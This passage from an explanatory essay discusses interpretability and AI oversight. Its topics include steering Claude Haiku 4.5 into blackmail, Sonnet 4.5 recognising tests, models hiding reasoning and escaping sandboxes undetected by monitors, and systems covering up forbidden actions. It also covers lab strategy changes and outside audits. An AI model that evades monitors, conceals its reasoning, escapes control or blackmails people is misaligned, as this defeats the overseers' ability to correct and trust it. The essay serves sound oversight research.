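Strengthening a feature can also prove less than it appears to. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail an engineer, Goel and colleagues strengthened several features related to desperation, and only one made the model blackmail. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that it would become that active in ordinary use.

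This kind of test also can't reveal what a reader has left out, because a reader that overlooks or conceals a dangerous mechanism makes no claim to check. One solution is to mix in models with planted flaws and count how many the reader finds. If it found all of 60 planted flaws, we could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of flaws like those. But real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, and the agents on AuditBench often failed to find a flaw even when they had good evidence.

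### Relying on behavioural tests

Overseers could also test how models behave instead of reading their internals. Such tests need no dictionary or trained reader, and they measure what people care about. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Henry recounts, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80 percent of them it said it suspected a test. Its researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this suspicion, deriving some from pairs of sentences as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Steering in random directions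 had neither effect.

The behavioural test alone would have given a misleading result of zero. To correct it, the researchers needed the model's weights, a comparison with random directions and some judgement about what the result meant, but they didn't have to read a graph or label any features. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, not that the model was scheming. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of scenarios.

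Newer models make the problem worse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

### Models that are harder to monitor

The institute published this finding on 2 December 2026 as part of a wider study of monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Overseers now typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. This approach can keep up as AI use grows, because more agents can review more transcripts, but it works less well if the text leaves out reasoning that matters.

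Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the study, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

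Another experiment tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

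These results weaken the case for relying on behavioural tests and low-effort screening, since most screening today depends on reading what models write. As a model's text becomes less informative, evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable but no easier to interpret. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### What two laboratories chose

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on specific safety problems instead. It planned to measure its progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a test model's hidden goal. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and to try complicated ones only when those fail.

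The team thinks the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems to have an impact. Its other reasons are that more capable models make realistic safety problems easier to study and that progress on the more ambitious work was disappointing. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and in hindsight it could not say how useful that accuracy was. It still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks they do better to build a dataset for it.

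The tools that need the most reading are most useful when nobody knows what is wrong, which is also when labelled examples or known answers help the reader least.

Critics thought the team was giving up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that major scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that always requiring interpretability methods to beat simpler ones will select for research that meets that standard, whether or not it leads to any understanding.

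Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

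Lindsey's reasons are mostly about a growing need for this work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also worries that text will become a less reliable guide to what models are thinking. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

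Both teams are in effect reserving their trained people for questions that simpler methods can't answer, which is close to keeping experts for investigations. Their choices are evidence of what well-informed researchers expect to be useful, but not of what works. The two announcements also agree less than they seem to, because DeepMind recommended reading a model's written reasoning as one of the simple methods to try first, and a year later Anthropic gave that method's decline as one reason for investing more in internal monitoring.

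### Explanations for doctors and other specialists

The argument that there are too few trained readers assumes that whoever reads an explanation must understand interpretability. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, instead proposes that an AI agent choose and operate the interpretability tools and that a specialist in another field judge the results. Its main example is a family doctor who doubts a diagnosis suggested by an AI system and asks how the system arrived at it.

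The explanation should use medical terms and describe what happened inside the model rather than try to persuade the doctor that the diagnosis is right. Barez would judge it by whether it helps the doctor notice mistakes. For example, it might show that the model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at the patient's age. A doctor who knows the patient belongs to a group where another cause is more likely could correct the model. The agent would then find the features or circuits responsible, change the model permanently and check for side effects.

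Whether an explanation helps doctors catch errors is a better standard than whether it sounds plausible. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in a set of diagnoses and comparing how many the doctors catch with and without the explanations. There are many more doctors than interpretability researchers, so relying on doctors would also greatly increase the number of possible readers.

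In one of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model ignored the flight, and the agenda suggests jet lag as the more likely diagnosis. Many doctors would think of a blood clot in the lung, which can follow a long flight and be fatal. The same explanation would be more useful to a doctor than to someone who knows only how the tools work. If someone permanently taught the model to think of jet lag, the mistake could affect every later patient with these symptoms.

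Barez presents this as a plan, not a finished system. The doctor would still depend on the agent to report the model's reasoning correctly, so the problem of the unreliable reader remains. It is also less obvious which specialist should check for deception or sabotage. A security engineer might recognise that an agent had no good reason to delete a file, but probably has no special insight into whether a model is hiding its aims.

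### Outside auditors

A company that interprets its own models could overlook or play down problems, so outside auditors would still be needed even if the tools improved. To examine a model's internals, they would need access to its weights or activations, a dictionary or other tool made for that model, and someone who can interpret the results. For a closed model, the company usually controls the first two.

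Many of the people with the right training work for the companies that auditors would examine. The UK AI Security Institute has its own researchers who have used probes and autoencoders in auditing games, but a smaller auditor might have to hire people from the companies or rely on the companies' own readings. The auditor could still rerun the important experiments, which takes less expertise than devising them but just as much access.

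*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces Anthropic's plan to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well Anthropic oversees the actions of its AI agents. If their access includes activations and interpretability tools, they could do much more than METR could after the OpenAI incident, but how much they would do depends on whether their organisations employ people trained to read what the tools produce.

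Henry suggests that auditors without such access run a smaller open model on the same text and read that model instead. This could show that a conversation contains something suspicious, but it can't show what the closed model computed. The substitute would also lack any hidden objective that the closed model developed during training.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028. It is unclear whether these audits will involve reading a model's internals. If auditors only have to confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures, they could work from documents, logs and interviews, without anyone trained in interpretability. They would have much more use for such a person, and for access to the model, if they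 had to judge whether the company's claims about the model's aims are true.
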